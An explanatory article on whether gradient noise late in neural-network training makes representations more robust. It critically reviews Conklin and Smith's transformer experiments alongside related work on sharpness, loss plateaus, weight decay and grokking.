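# Representational change after the training loss stops falling, and the role of gradient noise

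## Training loss, gradient noise and internal representations

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the training loss, a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on its training data. The loss usually falls quickly at first, then slowly, and eventually stops or nearly stops falling. Training often continues past this point, and every further step still changes the weights. Researchers disagree about what these late steps do inside the network. In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) propose that in small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), the late steps act like random disturbances, under which the network drifts toward internal patterns that are hard to disrupt.

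### Loss, batches and gradient noise

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one eighth gives 3 bits, and 1 gives 0 bits. The training loss is the average of these losses over all positions in all sequences. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) writes it out under its usual name, the mean next-token cross-entropy.

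For ordinary text this average cannot reach zero, because several continuations are often possible. Entropy is the average loss, in bits, of a predictor that knows the true probabilities of a random outcome: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and 0 for a coin with heads on both sides. However long a model trains on flips of a fair coin, it will never average less than 1 bit on new flips. Text also has entropy, and the loss of a model of limited size levels off somewhere above it. A language model's loss floor, the level at which its training loss has stopped or nearly stopped falling late in training, is therefore well above zero.

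To lower the loss, the training algorithm computes the gradient, a list that gives for each weight how fast the loss would change if that weight alone grew. It then moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η · G

Here G is the gradient and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Computing G exactly would mean running the whole training set through the network before every single step. That is out of the question for the language models of Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, each of which trained on 20 billion tokens. The algorithm instead uses a batch, a random sample of the data. Aach and colleagues tried batches from about 33,000 to 2.1 million tokens and peak learning rates from about 0.0005 to 0.016. With half a million tokens to a batch, 20 billion tokens last for some 38,000 steps.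 (Their optimiser, AdamW, also rescales the step for each weight according to its recent gradients, but it too starts from the batch gradient.)

The batch gradient is not quite G. The difference between the two is the gradient noise:

batch gradient = G + gradient noise

So far this equation is true by definition, and random sampling is what makes it informative. If the algorithm draws the batch at random, the noise averages to zero over many draws, and its covariance, as Aach and colleagues set out, equals the covariance of the gradients of single examples divided by the batch size. The typical size of the noise is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so the 64-fold increase from their smallest batch to their largest cuts the noise only eightfold. The learning rate multiplies both G and the noise, so a higher learning rate also adds more noise to the weights.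 Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, write every training step in this form, as a move along the full gradient plus random noise with mean zero.

The noise does not always shrink when G does. In the coin example, a model could have a single weight, the log-odds it assigns to heads. When this weight is zero, the model gives heads a probability of one half, which is correct. Each head contributes a slope of −½ and each tail a slope of +½. These cancel over all flips, so G is zero and the loss is at its minimum. But a batch of 100 flips rarely contains exactly 50 heads. The batch gradient therefore varies, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the weight keeps fluctuating for as long as training runs.

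### Representations and the equal-loss set

Between input and output, a network computes intermediate numbers called hidden activations. A transformer computes a list of them for every token at every layer. In Conklin and Smith's models, each list had 64, 128 or 256 entries. The representation of an input is the pattern of hidden activations that the network produces for it.

Networks that produce the same outputs can have different internal representations. For example, a network with one hidden unit that computes w₂ · w₁ · x returns x when both weights are 1 and also when w₁ = 2 and w₂ = ½, but the hidden activation is x in the first case and 2x in the second. Larger networks can represent the same function in far more ways. If a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves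 the output unchanged for any invertible matrix A.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives the complete set of best solutions for such two-layer linear networks. During random walks through this set, the output stayed fixed, but the hidden activations changed so much that a linear decoder fitted to the initial activations soon stopped working. To show how loosely the output constrains the hidden activations, the paper gives a solution whose activations form the outline of an elephant when plotted. In a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, the activations on 1,024 images were similarly reshaped into a picture of two elephants without changing the network's predicted labels on the training set.

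Language models have this freedom as well. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a transformer gives the same outputs for any input after a suitable rotation of its weights. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) applied such rotations to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They multiplied the weight matrices by a rotation on one side of each block and undid it on the other. The output did not change, but a few extremely large activations disappeared. Rounding does less damage without these outliers. With weights and activations both cut to 4 bits, which allows only 16 levels, the model with 70 billion weights kept 99% of its accuracy on tasks for which it was given no examples. So two sets of weights can compute the same outputs but differ considerably in how well they tolerate small errors. The researchers applied the rotation after training,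 though, so the result is not evidence that training moves toward such weights on its own.

The equal-loss set consists of all the weight settings with the lowest loss. In a landscape where position stands for the weights and height for the loss, this set is like the level floor of a long valley. One can walk far along the floor without climbing, but a step to either side leads uphill. For the network with one hidden unit that is trained to return its input, the valley floor is the curve w₁ · w₂ = 1.

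In real networks the floor has very many dimensions. Li and colleagues calculate that when a network fits its training data exactly, D − n dimensions remain free, where D is the number of weights and n is the number of training examples, each of which puts one independent condition on the weights. A network with a million weights and 50,000 such examples would have a floor of 950,000 dimensions. This count does not apply to language models, which never predict every token with certainty, but the rotations alone still give a transformer a continuous family of weight settings with equal loss.

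### Sharpness

Places on the valley floor are equally low, but the walls can be steep in one place and gentle in another. Suppose that every weight receives an independent random push with standard deviation s. The expected loss then becomes

E[loss after the push] ≈ loss + ½ · s² · tr(H)

where H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss, and tr(H) is its trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, derive the formula in a few lines. They expand the loss around the current weights to second order. The slope terms average out, because a push up is as likely as a push down. Terms that mix two different weights also average out, since the pushes are independent. What remains is the curvature along each weight times the average squared push, s², with the factor ½ from the expansion.

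The sharpness of the loss at a point is the trace of the Hessian there, and low sharpness is called flatness. Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra (2023), in *How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations*, illustrate sharpness with the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the squared error of the one-unit network on a single example. Where this loss is zero, the trace is 2(w₁² + w₂²). The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss, but the trace is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Pushes with s = 0.1 raise the expected loss to about 0.02 at (1, 1) and to about 1 at (10, 0.1).

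Robustness to weight noise measures how little the loss rises under small random changes to the weights. It is the same as flatness, at least when those changes are independent and equally large across weights. Gradient noise is generally neither independent nor equally large across weights, so the formula alone does not describe what training does.

In the wider literature, "sharpness" often means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the single steepest direction. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) describes this as the most commonly studied measure. The largest eigenvalue determines whether training stays stable at a given learning rate. The trace adds up the curvature over all directions, so it is the relevant measure when noise reaches every weight. Ahn and colleagues prefer the trace for a different reason, citing experiments in which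 the largest eigenvalue had little to do with how well a model performs on new data. The full Hessian of a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store, but its trace can be estimated from the Hessian's products with random vectors. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this every 4,000 steps while training language models.

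### Mutual information and compression

Much of the evidence on late training concerns how much information a representation retains about its input. The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits by which knowing one lowers the entropy of the other, on average. For example, a friend's report of a fair coin flip supplies 1 bit if it is always correct, 0.53 bits if it is wrong one time in ten, and none if the friend was watching a different coin. In this literature, compression means that the measured mutual information between a representation and the input falls during training.

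A representation can change without being compressed. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) treat a whole hidden layer as one random variable and point out that any reversible recoding of it preserves its mutual information with the input. For example, when the weights of a two-layer network with one weight per layer go from (1, 1) to (2, ½), every hidden activation doubles, but the layer loses no information about the input.

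Activations are continuous numbers, so researchers usually sort them into bins before counting bits. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 bins per neuron. Conklin and Smith divided each dimension into equal bins between its lowest and highest values. They acknowledge that such an estimate reflects how tightly the activations cluster more than it reflects their true entropy.

### Three separate claims

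Conklin and Smith make three claims about late training within a few paragraphs: representations change while the loss is flat, gradient noise causes the change, and the change makes the representations more robust. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, although the three are easy to conflate.

The random walks of Braun and colleagues prove that representations can change greatly while the loss stays constant, but the team built those walks by hand, and a training run might not produce such changes. Finding out requires measuring representations alongside the loss during training. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning is Forgetting* for OLMo2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. As its loss levelled off, its representations began to approach a theoretical limit at which they would keep only the information about the input that helps to predict what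 follows, though this observation does not identify the cause.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can also change a network's representation after the loss stops falling. Many training runs use it, including those of Aach and colleagues for their language models. If the one-unit network starts at (10, 0.1) and trains with weight decay but no noise, the large weight shrinks and the gradient raises the small one to keep the product near 1. The network moves along the valley floor toward equal weights of about 1. Its representation changes while the loss stays almost constant, and its sharpness falls from about 200 to about 4. To attribute a change to gradient noise, an experimenter has to vary the noise and hold everything else fixed, for instance by changing the batch size.

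Noise could also cause change without any gain in robustness, if it moved the weights along the floor with no preferred direction. Robustness can also mean robustness to activation noise, which is how little the output changes under small random changes to the hidden activations. In the one-unit network, the flat setting (1, 1) is more robust to weight noise, but the sharp setting (10, 0.1) is more robust to activation noise. An error of 0.1 in the hidden activation shifts the output by 0.1 at the flat setting but by only 0.01 at the sharp one, because the second weight multiplies the error.

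## The argument that noisy updates favour robust representations

Conklin and Smith came to gradient noise while studying something else. They were measuring how a transformer organises its representations of sentences, and the organisation kept changing long after the model had mastered its training data. Their explanation takes only a few sentences. Spelled out, it has six premises:

1. Early in training, the loss reaches its floor.
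2. From then on, the updates to the weights are mostly noise.
3. Under constant random disturbance, a network keeps its low loss only where its weights tolerate the disturbance.
4. Its representations therefore become robust to noise.
5. The compression that appears in the measurements is the sign of this robustness.
6. Robust representations generalise better, so the network begins to succeed on unfamiliar kinds of input.

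Conklin and Smith did not measure the gradients of their own models. They base their claim that late updates are mostly noise on Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who compared such updates to "gaussian noise with very small means". Conklin and Smith expect robustness because the network has to keep encoding its input while noisy updates disturb it. If a small disturbance could ruin the encoding, the loss would start to rise again.

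How much this rules out depends on the size of the noise, because weak noise leaves even quite fragile weights in place. In the one-unit network, random pushes of 0.01 to each weight add 0.01 to the expected loss at the sharp setting (10, 0.1) and 0.0002 at the flat setting (1, 1). Both increases are probably too small to see on a loss curve.

The premises also do not imply that robustness keeps growing after the loss stops falling. If the loss stays flat from some step onward, the weights at that step were already robust to the noise they were receiving. For them to become more robust, noise would have to push them steadily toward flatter regions of the loss landscape, and Conklin and Smith do not describe a mechanism for this.

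### The models and the tasks

Both tasks in the experiment were semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal expression. In CFQ, the larger dataset, with 100,000 training examples, the model turns questions about films into database queries. In SLOG it turns sentences into logical formulas. Each dataset has a second test set, produced by the same grammar as the training data but designed to be hard, with familiar words in combinations that are absent from the training data. Success on such a test is called out-of-distribution generalisation. For CFQ, Conklin and Smith used the hardest available split into training and test data.

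They trained small transformers from scratch. A two-layer encoder turned each sentence into one vector per token, and a one-layer decoder produced the output from these vectors. They used three model sizes, with 64, 128 or 256 entries per vector, and trained each size with ten random seeds. All measurements were made on the encoder's vectors for the entire training set.

The main measure is the average entropy of a single dimension. After cutting each dimension into N equal bins, the researchers counted how many token vectors fell into each. The entropy is

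H = (1/D) · Σ_d Σ_n −p_dn · log p_dn

where D is the number of dimensions and p_dn is the share of vectors whose value in dimension d lies in bin n. They added a small correction for sample size and divided by the largest possible value, log N. A score of 1 then means that the values spread evenly over all the bins, and 0 means that they all fall into one. With four bins, for instance, values that split evenly between two of them score 0.5.

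If the encoder always gives the same vector to the same token in the same sentence, this entropy equals the information that a dimension's bin carries about the input. A fall in the entropy therefore counts as compression.

Three further measures group the vectors by a label, which is either the word a vector stands for, its part of speech, or a bigram (a pair of neighbouring tokens). Variation is the entropy that remains among vectors with the same label. Regularity is how much knowing the label lowers the entropy. Disentanglement, which runs from 0 to 1, is how far the vectors with one label lie from the rest. The bigram measures roughly indicate how much a vector reflects the context of its word.

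### What happened during training

The mid-sized model reached ceiling accuracy on the CFQ training data by about step 1,000. Until then, its vectors had been lining up with individual words and parts of speech. Afterwards, the entropy fell gradually over thousands of steps while bigram regularity rose, meaning that vectors for the same word in different contexts separated into distinct clusters. The model began to succeed on the out-of-distribution questions about 10,000 steps after it had mastered its training data.

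A model can reach ceiling accuracy before its loss reaches its floor. If it gives every correct output token a probability of 0.9, it can make no mistakes and still have a loss of 0.15 bits per token. Raising the probability to 0.999 would lower the loss to about 0.001 bits. Conklin and Smith write that the loss approaches its floor asymptotically, so it was still falling slightly. Some of the late change may therefore come from ordinary gradient descent.

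The late success was also modest. By the end of training, the mid-sized model had mastered the training data but answered only 7.6% of the out-of-distribution CFQ questions and 27.8% of the SLOG ones correctly.

The compression was also small. The mid-sized model's normalised entropy on CFQ ended at 0.953, and the score cannot go much above 1, so it fell by at most about 0.05. Knowing which word a vector stood for lowered the entropy from 0.953 to 0.900, and knowing the bigram lowered it to 0.837. The word and its neighbour therefore left most of the spread within a dimension unexplained.

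### Correlations with the loss

To find out whether the loss was shaping the representations, Conklin and Smith trained the mid-sized model 100 times on SLOG. At each stage of training, they ranked the runs by loss and by each measure, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the runs from highest to lowest on a measure also ranked them from lowest to highest loss.

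Between steps 100 and 200, higher values on all four word-level measures went with lower loss. This remained true of regularity and disentanglement until about step 600, but variation reversed. From step 280, runs whose vectors for the same word varied less had lower loss. The strongest correlations were −0.58 for word disentanglement and −0.71 for part-of-speech disentanglement. All of the correlations faded after about step 600, roughly when the training error levelled off. Conklin and Smith consider this consistent with the idea that the later updates are mostly noise. If the objective no longer favours one structure over another, something else must be driving the change.

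The correlations could also fade because every run has nearly the same loss, so the order of the runs depends on tiny differences, many of them accidental. If every student in a class gets full marks on an exam, marks cannot correlate with hours of study, even if the students all earned their marks by studying. Similarly, the loss could still be shaping the representations of all 100 runs in the same way without being correlated with them. A direct test would compare the size of the average gradient with the size of the noise.

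The evidence also comes from two different tasks. The correlations fade around step 600 on SLOG, while the ceiling accuracy at step 1,000 and the late generalisation are results from CFQ.

### Which runs generalised best

Conklin and Smith also found that, across the ten runs of the mid-sized model on CFQ, those with higher bigram disentanglement at the end of training tended to score higher on the out-of-distribution questions (r = 0.65, p = 0.04). Bigram regularity had a similar correlation with these scores (r = 0.61, p = 0.06). This makes sense because the questions put known words into new contexts, and the decoder may interpret a new context more easily if the encoder keeps contexts apart.

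With only ten runs, however, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.65 extends from about 0.03 to 0.91. The runs also barely differed in accuracy, which the correlation is meant to explain, since their reported margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. And the researchers chose to report the measures with the clearest effect from around ten, counting each type of label separately. Ten independent tests of measures with no real relation to accuracy would give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time.

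Even if the correlation is real, it concerns how well the model separates contexts. The argument about noise depends on the more robust runs, or at least the more compressed ones, generalising better, and Conklin and Smith do not report such a result.

The other evidence for a link between robustness and generalisation is that out-of-distribution success came after a long stretch of compression. But everything else that changes slowly during training had also been changing by then, so the timing doesn't show that compression was the cause.

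### Why wider models compress more

Wider models had lower entropy per dimension and did better on both tasks. This seems to conflict with a common view in cognitive science that people generalise well because limited memory forces them to find simple rules, which would imply that the smallest model should compress the most. Conklin and Smith explain the result by comparing representations with Morse code.

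A telegraph operator who sends each of 26 letters as a single symbol needs 26 different symbols. With only two symbols, each letter needs five positions, which allow 32 combinations. The message gets longer, but each symbol is easier to recognise on a noisy line. Suppose the symbols are voltages evenly spaced from −1 to 1. With 26 voltages, neighbours are 0.08 apart, and an error of more than 0.04 can turn one letter into the next. With two, the voltages are 2 apart and can withstand errors of up to 1.

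In this comparison, each hidden dimension is one position in the message, and the bins are the alphabet. A model with 256 dimensions has a longer message than one with 64, so it needs fewer distinct values in each dimension. According to Conklin and Smith, wide models use this to make their representations more robust to noise.

The mid-sized model's representations were far from a two-symbol code like Morse code, though. If the range of each dimension were divided into ten bins, a code with two equally common symbols would have a normalised entropy of 0.30. The measured value of 0.953 corresponds to about nine equally common symbols out of a possible ten.

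A simpler explanation is that every model had to encode the same sentences, and a wider model can spread them over more dimensions. Each dimension then has less to encode, with or without noise. The Morse comparison would gain support if wide models compressed less when trained with weaker gradient noise, but Conklin and Smith did not train any models this way.

Moreover, noise on a telegraph line disturbs the message, which corresponds to the hidden activations, whereas gradient noise disturbs the weights. In the one-unit network, the setting that is more robust to noise in the weights is less robust to noise in the activations.

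### Compression as a sign of robustness

The inference from compression to robustness is weak even apart from noise, because the entropy measure can stay the same when robustness changes. In the one-unit network, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have hidden activations of x and 10x. The bins scale with the activations, so both settings have exactly the same entropy, even though the second is far sharper.

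The measure can also change when robustness stays the same. With three bins per dimension, four vectors at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a normalised entropy of 0.63, because half of the values in each dimension lie in the lowest bin and half in the highest. Rotating this square by 45 degrees raises the entropy to 0.95, because a quarter of the values in each dimension then lie in each outer bin and half in the middle one. The vectors are as far apart as before, and random errors of equal size in all directions are no more likely to confuse them. Conklin and Smith describe their estimate as invariant to linear transformations, but it is invariant only to stretching or shifting single dimensions. Later weights in a transformer can often compensate for a rotation, so drift along the equal-loss set could change the measured entropy without changing the representation's robustness.

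A third difficulty is that low entropy can be good or bad for robustness. Entropy tends to fall when vectors for the same word in the same context draw closer together, which makes the clusters easier for the decoder to tell apart. But it can also fall because different clusters move closer to each other, and then a smaller error is enough to confuse them. In the extreme case, all tokens share one vector and the representation is useless. The rise in bigram disentanglement suggests that the clusters for different contexts were separating. This is the experiment's best evidence that the compression was the kind that helps robustness, though it is indirect.

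### Noise and robustness without a test

Conklin and Smith took their training settings from the papers that introduced the datasets and the transformer. They varied the width of the model but not the batch size or learning rate, so the experiment has no condition with more or less gradient noise. Their results are therefore consistent with any process that slowly changes the weights late in training, including weight decay or a loss that is still falling slightly.

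Dropout, which is part of the original transformer recipe, is another candidate. It sets a random share of the activations to zero at each training step. If the models used it, it trained them to tolerate noisy activations from the first step, and this alone could make their representations more robust.

The researchers also did not measure robustness. They inferred it from the fall in entropy, without perturbing a trained model. A simple test would be to save the weights at step 1,000 and at the end of training, add random changes of the same size to both, and compare how much the loss rises. The same could be done with the hidden activations. These tests would take little compute with models this small, and Conklin and Smith have published code that trains them on CFQ.

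### The argument in Conklin's thesis

Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), reprints the study as a chapter with minimal changes. The chapter adds diagrams that explain the measures, but no new experiment on noise. The next chapter extends the measurements to language models, and its results complicate the argument.

Binning every dimension takes too much memory in large models, so Conklin developed another estimate, called soft entropy. It compares each vector's direction with a set of random reference directions, usually 50, and measures how evenly the vectors spread among them. Since the reference directions have no preferred orientation, rotating all of a layer's vectors together should change the result only slightly.

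Conklin first applied this estimate to five runs of BERT, a Google language model that learns to fill in missing words. Over two million training steps, the entropy fluctuated slightly but showed no overall compression. The representations still changed, as vectors for different words overlapped more and those for different bigrams and trigrams became easier to tell apart. In five runs of Pythia, a model that predicts the next word, entropy did fall late in training. Each Pythia model had 410 million weights, similar in scale to BERT.

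Both kinds of model received noisy updates throughout training. If noise alone were enough to cause compression, BERT should have compressed too. Conklin suggests several reasons for the difference, including that BERT may have trained too briefly and that the two models have different objectives. The chapter does not track the loss alongside the entropy, so we cannot tell whether either model had reached its loss floor. The later OLMo2 study by Conklin and colleagues also relied on released checkpoints and could not vary the noise.

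The relation between size and compression is also less consistent in language models. Conklin compared Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, using slices of 32 dimensions so that width would not distort the comparison. Only the largest models began to compress more, and the 12-billion-weight model had nearly the same entropy per slice as the smallest. Conklin again explains the compression in large models by analogy with Morse code.

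The thesis also includes a better test of whether compression predicts performance. It uses 25 BERT models that differ only in their random seeds. Other researchers had trained five versions of each on particular tasks, and Conklin compared their scores with the entropy of the original models. The correlation was 0.04 (p = 0.66) for judging whether one sentence follows from another and −0.15 (p = 0.09) for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, neither of which is significant. The share of information that concerned context predicted scores on the first task better, with a correlation of 0.41. However, the p-values treat the 125 scores as independent although they come from only 25 original models, so even this result is less certain than it looks.

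In another chapter, Conklin improved out-of-distribution generalisation by changing the training objective to reward updates on one batch that also lowered the loss on a batch of similar examples. On COGS, a parsing task related to SLOG, this raised a transformer's accuracy from 58.6% to 66.7%. The chapter predates the entropy measures and does not examine the representations, so it does not show whether they became more compressed or more robust.

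Conklin plans to compare the representations that different optimisers produce. Changing the optimiser would change how batch gradients turn into weight updates, and so the noise in the updates, but it would also change much else. Conklin also proposes adding the structural measures to the training objective. Researchers could then make some models compress more than others at the same batch size and learning rate, and see whether the more compressed models generalise better.

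## Three ways in which a loss curve can be flat

The argument about noise assumes that the loss has reached its floor, but a loss curve can also be flat above it. On an early plateau, the loss has stalled well above the lowest value it will reach. A network that has fitted a fixed set of examples can bring its training loss close to zero. A language model's loss levels off above the entropy of text. Representations can change in all three situations, but the remaining causes of change differ.

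### Early plateaus

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with exact solutions, such as adding binary numbers, exploring a graph, and finding which consecutive integers in a list have the largest sum. No model saw a training example more than once, so none could succeed by memorising. On six of the tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training compute and then fell abruptly. The loss followed a similar pattern within single training runs.

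Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to find out what was happening on the flat stretch. Each probe was a simple model that used the transformer's hidden activations to predict an intermediate result of a standard algorithm, such as the carry in addition or the queue of points still to be explored in a graph. They fitted each probe on 10,000 examples that the transformer had not trained on and tested it on 1,000 more. For comparison, they probed the same network with random weights. Several intermediate results became easier to predict before the loss dropped, and the researchers call these "quiet features".

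Binary addition shows how a network can make such progress without lowering its loss. Each output bit depends on two input bits and a carry, and it flips if any one of the three flips. A network that has computed the carry but still lacks one of the input bits can do no better than chance, so its loss on that output stays at 1 bit until it has all three.

The team also removed features from trained models by shifting the activations until the probe gave both answers equal probability. Removing the carry from a model that added 16-bit numbers raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. In graph search, removing the queue raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.13. But removing one quiet feature, an input bit needed for the next output, made no difference to 16-bit addition, although it raised the 32-bit model's loss to 0.79.

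The addition models had solved the task before the removal, since their loss was almost zero. The test therefore shows that finished models depend on these features, but it does not show what the features did during the plateau. In the runs with the most compute, many quiet features became harder to detect again after the loss dropped, perhaps because the models had found other ways to represent the same information.

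*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines a plateau more closely in a one-layer transformer. The model received 16 numbers from 1 to 16 and had to copy the first, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Every training step used 256 new sequences.

The model soon learned to copy the first number, and then the loss stalled. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its output tokens were identical to the token that followed. Its hidden activations at different output positions had become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. From step 50 to step 150, the loss hardly fell, but the repetition and the similarity both declined. Over the same steps, the model's attention, which determines how much each position draws on the others, shifted to the numbers that each sum required.

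Gopalani and Hu changed the length of the plateau by intervening on the attention. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start, the similarity peaked at only about 0.6 and the model learned the task sooner. When they cut this attention to a half or a fifth, the plateau lasted longer. A model that started with a trained model's attention weights and embeddings had no significant plateau. Starting with trained embeddings alone, or with the trained layers that follow attention, did not help.

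These runs had no weight decay, so a regulariser cannot explain the progress. Noise alone would be unlikely to move attention steadily toward exactly the positions the task requires. The most likely cause is a weak gradient that keeps pointing in much the same direction, so that its effect adds up over many steps. However, neither team measured this gradient, and both trained on random batches, so noise could have contributed.

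Gopalani and Hu also examined language models. They had Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights generate eight tokens in answer to each of 100 science questions. The average similarity between hidden activations was between 0.4 and 0.65 at random initialisation, but rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo2 7B it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. This confirms that language models go through the same collapse, but only at the very beginning of pre-training, when their loss is usually falling fast, so it is not evidence about late training. It also shows that hidden activations can become similar because a model has learned very little, which is another reason not to treat compression as a sign of robustness.

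### Grokking

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. With 12 hours, 9 + 5 gives 2, and with p hours, a + b gives the remainder when the sum is divided by p. In one experiment, *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) set p to 17, trained a network on 158 of the 289 possible pairs of numbers, and tested it on the rest. The network had learned all the training pairs by about step 400 but did not reach 90% accuracy on the test pairs until about step 10,500. Power and colleagues described this kind of delay in 2022 and named it grokking.

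The network in this experiment trained on the full batch of 158 pairs at every step, so the gradient noise was zero. Grokking therefore does not require gradient noise.

In most experiments, weight decay is the main cause of change after the loss flattens. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) explains how this works using a model that has two weights and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so it fits the example whenever its weights add up to 2. Starting from (−1, 1), gradient descent reaches (0, 2) in about ten steps. The model now gets 1 + 1 right, but it would answer 6 for 5 + 3. Weight decay continues to push down the sum of the squared weights, while the loss keeps the sum of the weights close to 2. The sum of squares is 4 at (0, 2) and 2 at (1, 1), so over the next few hundred steps the weights move along the equal-loss set to (1, 1), where the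 model can add any two numbers.

Musat proves a general version of this result for smooth networks trained without noise, with squared-error loss, very small steps and very weak weight decay. Near the equal-loss set, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to the set, so it holds the weights close to the set but does not push them along it. Weight decay moves them along the set in whichever direction shrinks them fastest.

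Weight decay also predicts roughly how long the delay will be. At each step, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If memorising the data leads to weights of overall size R, and the general solution has the smaller size r, the time needed to shrink from one to the other is about

steps ≈ (1 / ηλ) · ln(R / r)

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tests a law of this kind on transformers with ηλ = 0.001. At this rate, weight decay alone would halve the weights in about 700 steps. The delay was 960 steps for modular addition with p = 97, and 3,320 steps for modular multiplication, where the gap in weight size was larger. On sparse parity, where the model must determine whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1, training and test accuracy rose together. The theory predicts no delay when memorising needs no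 larger weights than the general solution.

Other penalties on the weights can replace weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), networks grokked with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The sum of the squared weights, which weight decay would have reduced, rose in the process.

Batch noise could still affect grokking when it is present. In *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026) included it in a theory of Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives. They again found that the delay is roughly inversely proportional to ηλ, and batch size had only a weak effect. The theory assumes small learning rates and large batches, and their experiments on modular addition and on combining permutations broadly agreed with it.

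Luo and colleagues also observed that the gradient noise shrank rapidly late in training. This is expected when every training example has one correct answer, because the gradient from an example is roughly proportional to the probability the model gives to wrong answers. Once that probability is close to zero for every example, the gradients and the differences between them are tiny. But Adam, like AdamW, rescales its steps, so even tiny gradients can produce steps of normal length. The theory accounts for this, and batch size still has little effect.

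An older experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests that steady gradients matter more than fluctuating ones. They made grokking more than 50 times faster by amplifying the part of the gradient that changes slowly from step to step, according to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026).

### Flatness does not cause grokking by itself

Gradient noise might still promote generalisation indirectly, by moving weights to flatter regions. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) tested whether flatness would be enough by training small transformers on modular addition with the full batch. Some runs used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours flat regions by computing each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, although they reached the flattest solutions. Of the 200 runs with weight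 decay, some of which also used SAM, 99% generalised. Adding SAM to weight decay made generalisation happen up to four times sooner.

Harwani also constructs two networks that fit the training data perfectly and have the same sharpness, as measured by the Hessian trace. One has memorised its examples, with each hidden unit responding to a single training example. The other has learned the rule, and each of its hidden units responds to a pattern that many inputs share. With enough examples, the memorising network has larger weights, so weight decay favours the network that has learned the rule.

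SAM pushes the weights in deliberately chosen directions, so the experiments do not imitate gradient noise. They also measured sharpness mainly by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which can fall just because a model becomes more confident in its answers. Still, they are evidence against the idea that flatter weights must generalise better. In a related result, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that the volume of the low-loss region around the weights decreased steadily during grokking on modular arithmetic, although drift toward noise-tolerant weights should tend to enlarge it.

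Training directly for robustness can help, however. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) added a term to the training objective that favours models whose output changes little when all their inputs receive random noise. Training took about 35% less time on tasks such as modular addition. This supports a link between robustness and generalisation, but it doesn't show that gradient noise has a similar effect, because the robustness came from a term designed to produce it.

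### Hidden change without noise or weight decay

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) uses a simple model to show that grokking can also occur without noise or weight decay. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one weak feature that always matches the label, and hundreds of random features unrelated to it. With 400 examples and 360 random features, the model can quickly get most of the training labels right by using chance correlations between the random features and the labels. It learns the weak feature much more slowly because that feature produces a small gradient, so test accuracy rises late. Strong weight decay can prevent the model from ever generalising well.

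The training loss in this model is still above zero when the accuracy levels off. If there are fewer random features than examples, their chance correlations with the labels cannot fit every label exactly, and the remaining error produces a gradient toward the useful feature. The gradient disappears when the random features outnumber the examples and can fit every label exactly, and the model then never does better than chance on new data. What looks like late learning at zero loss can therefore be ordinary gradient descent on a nonzero loss while accuracy is flat.

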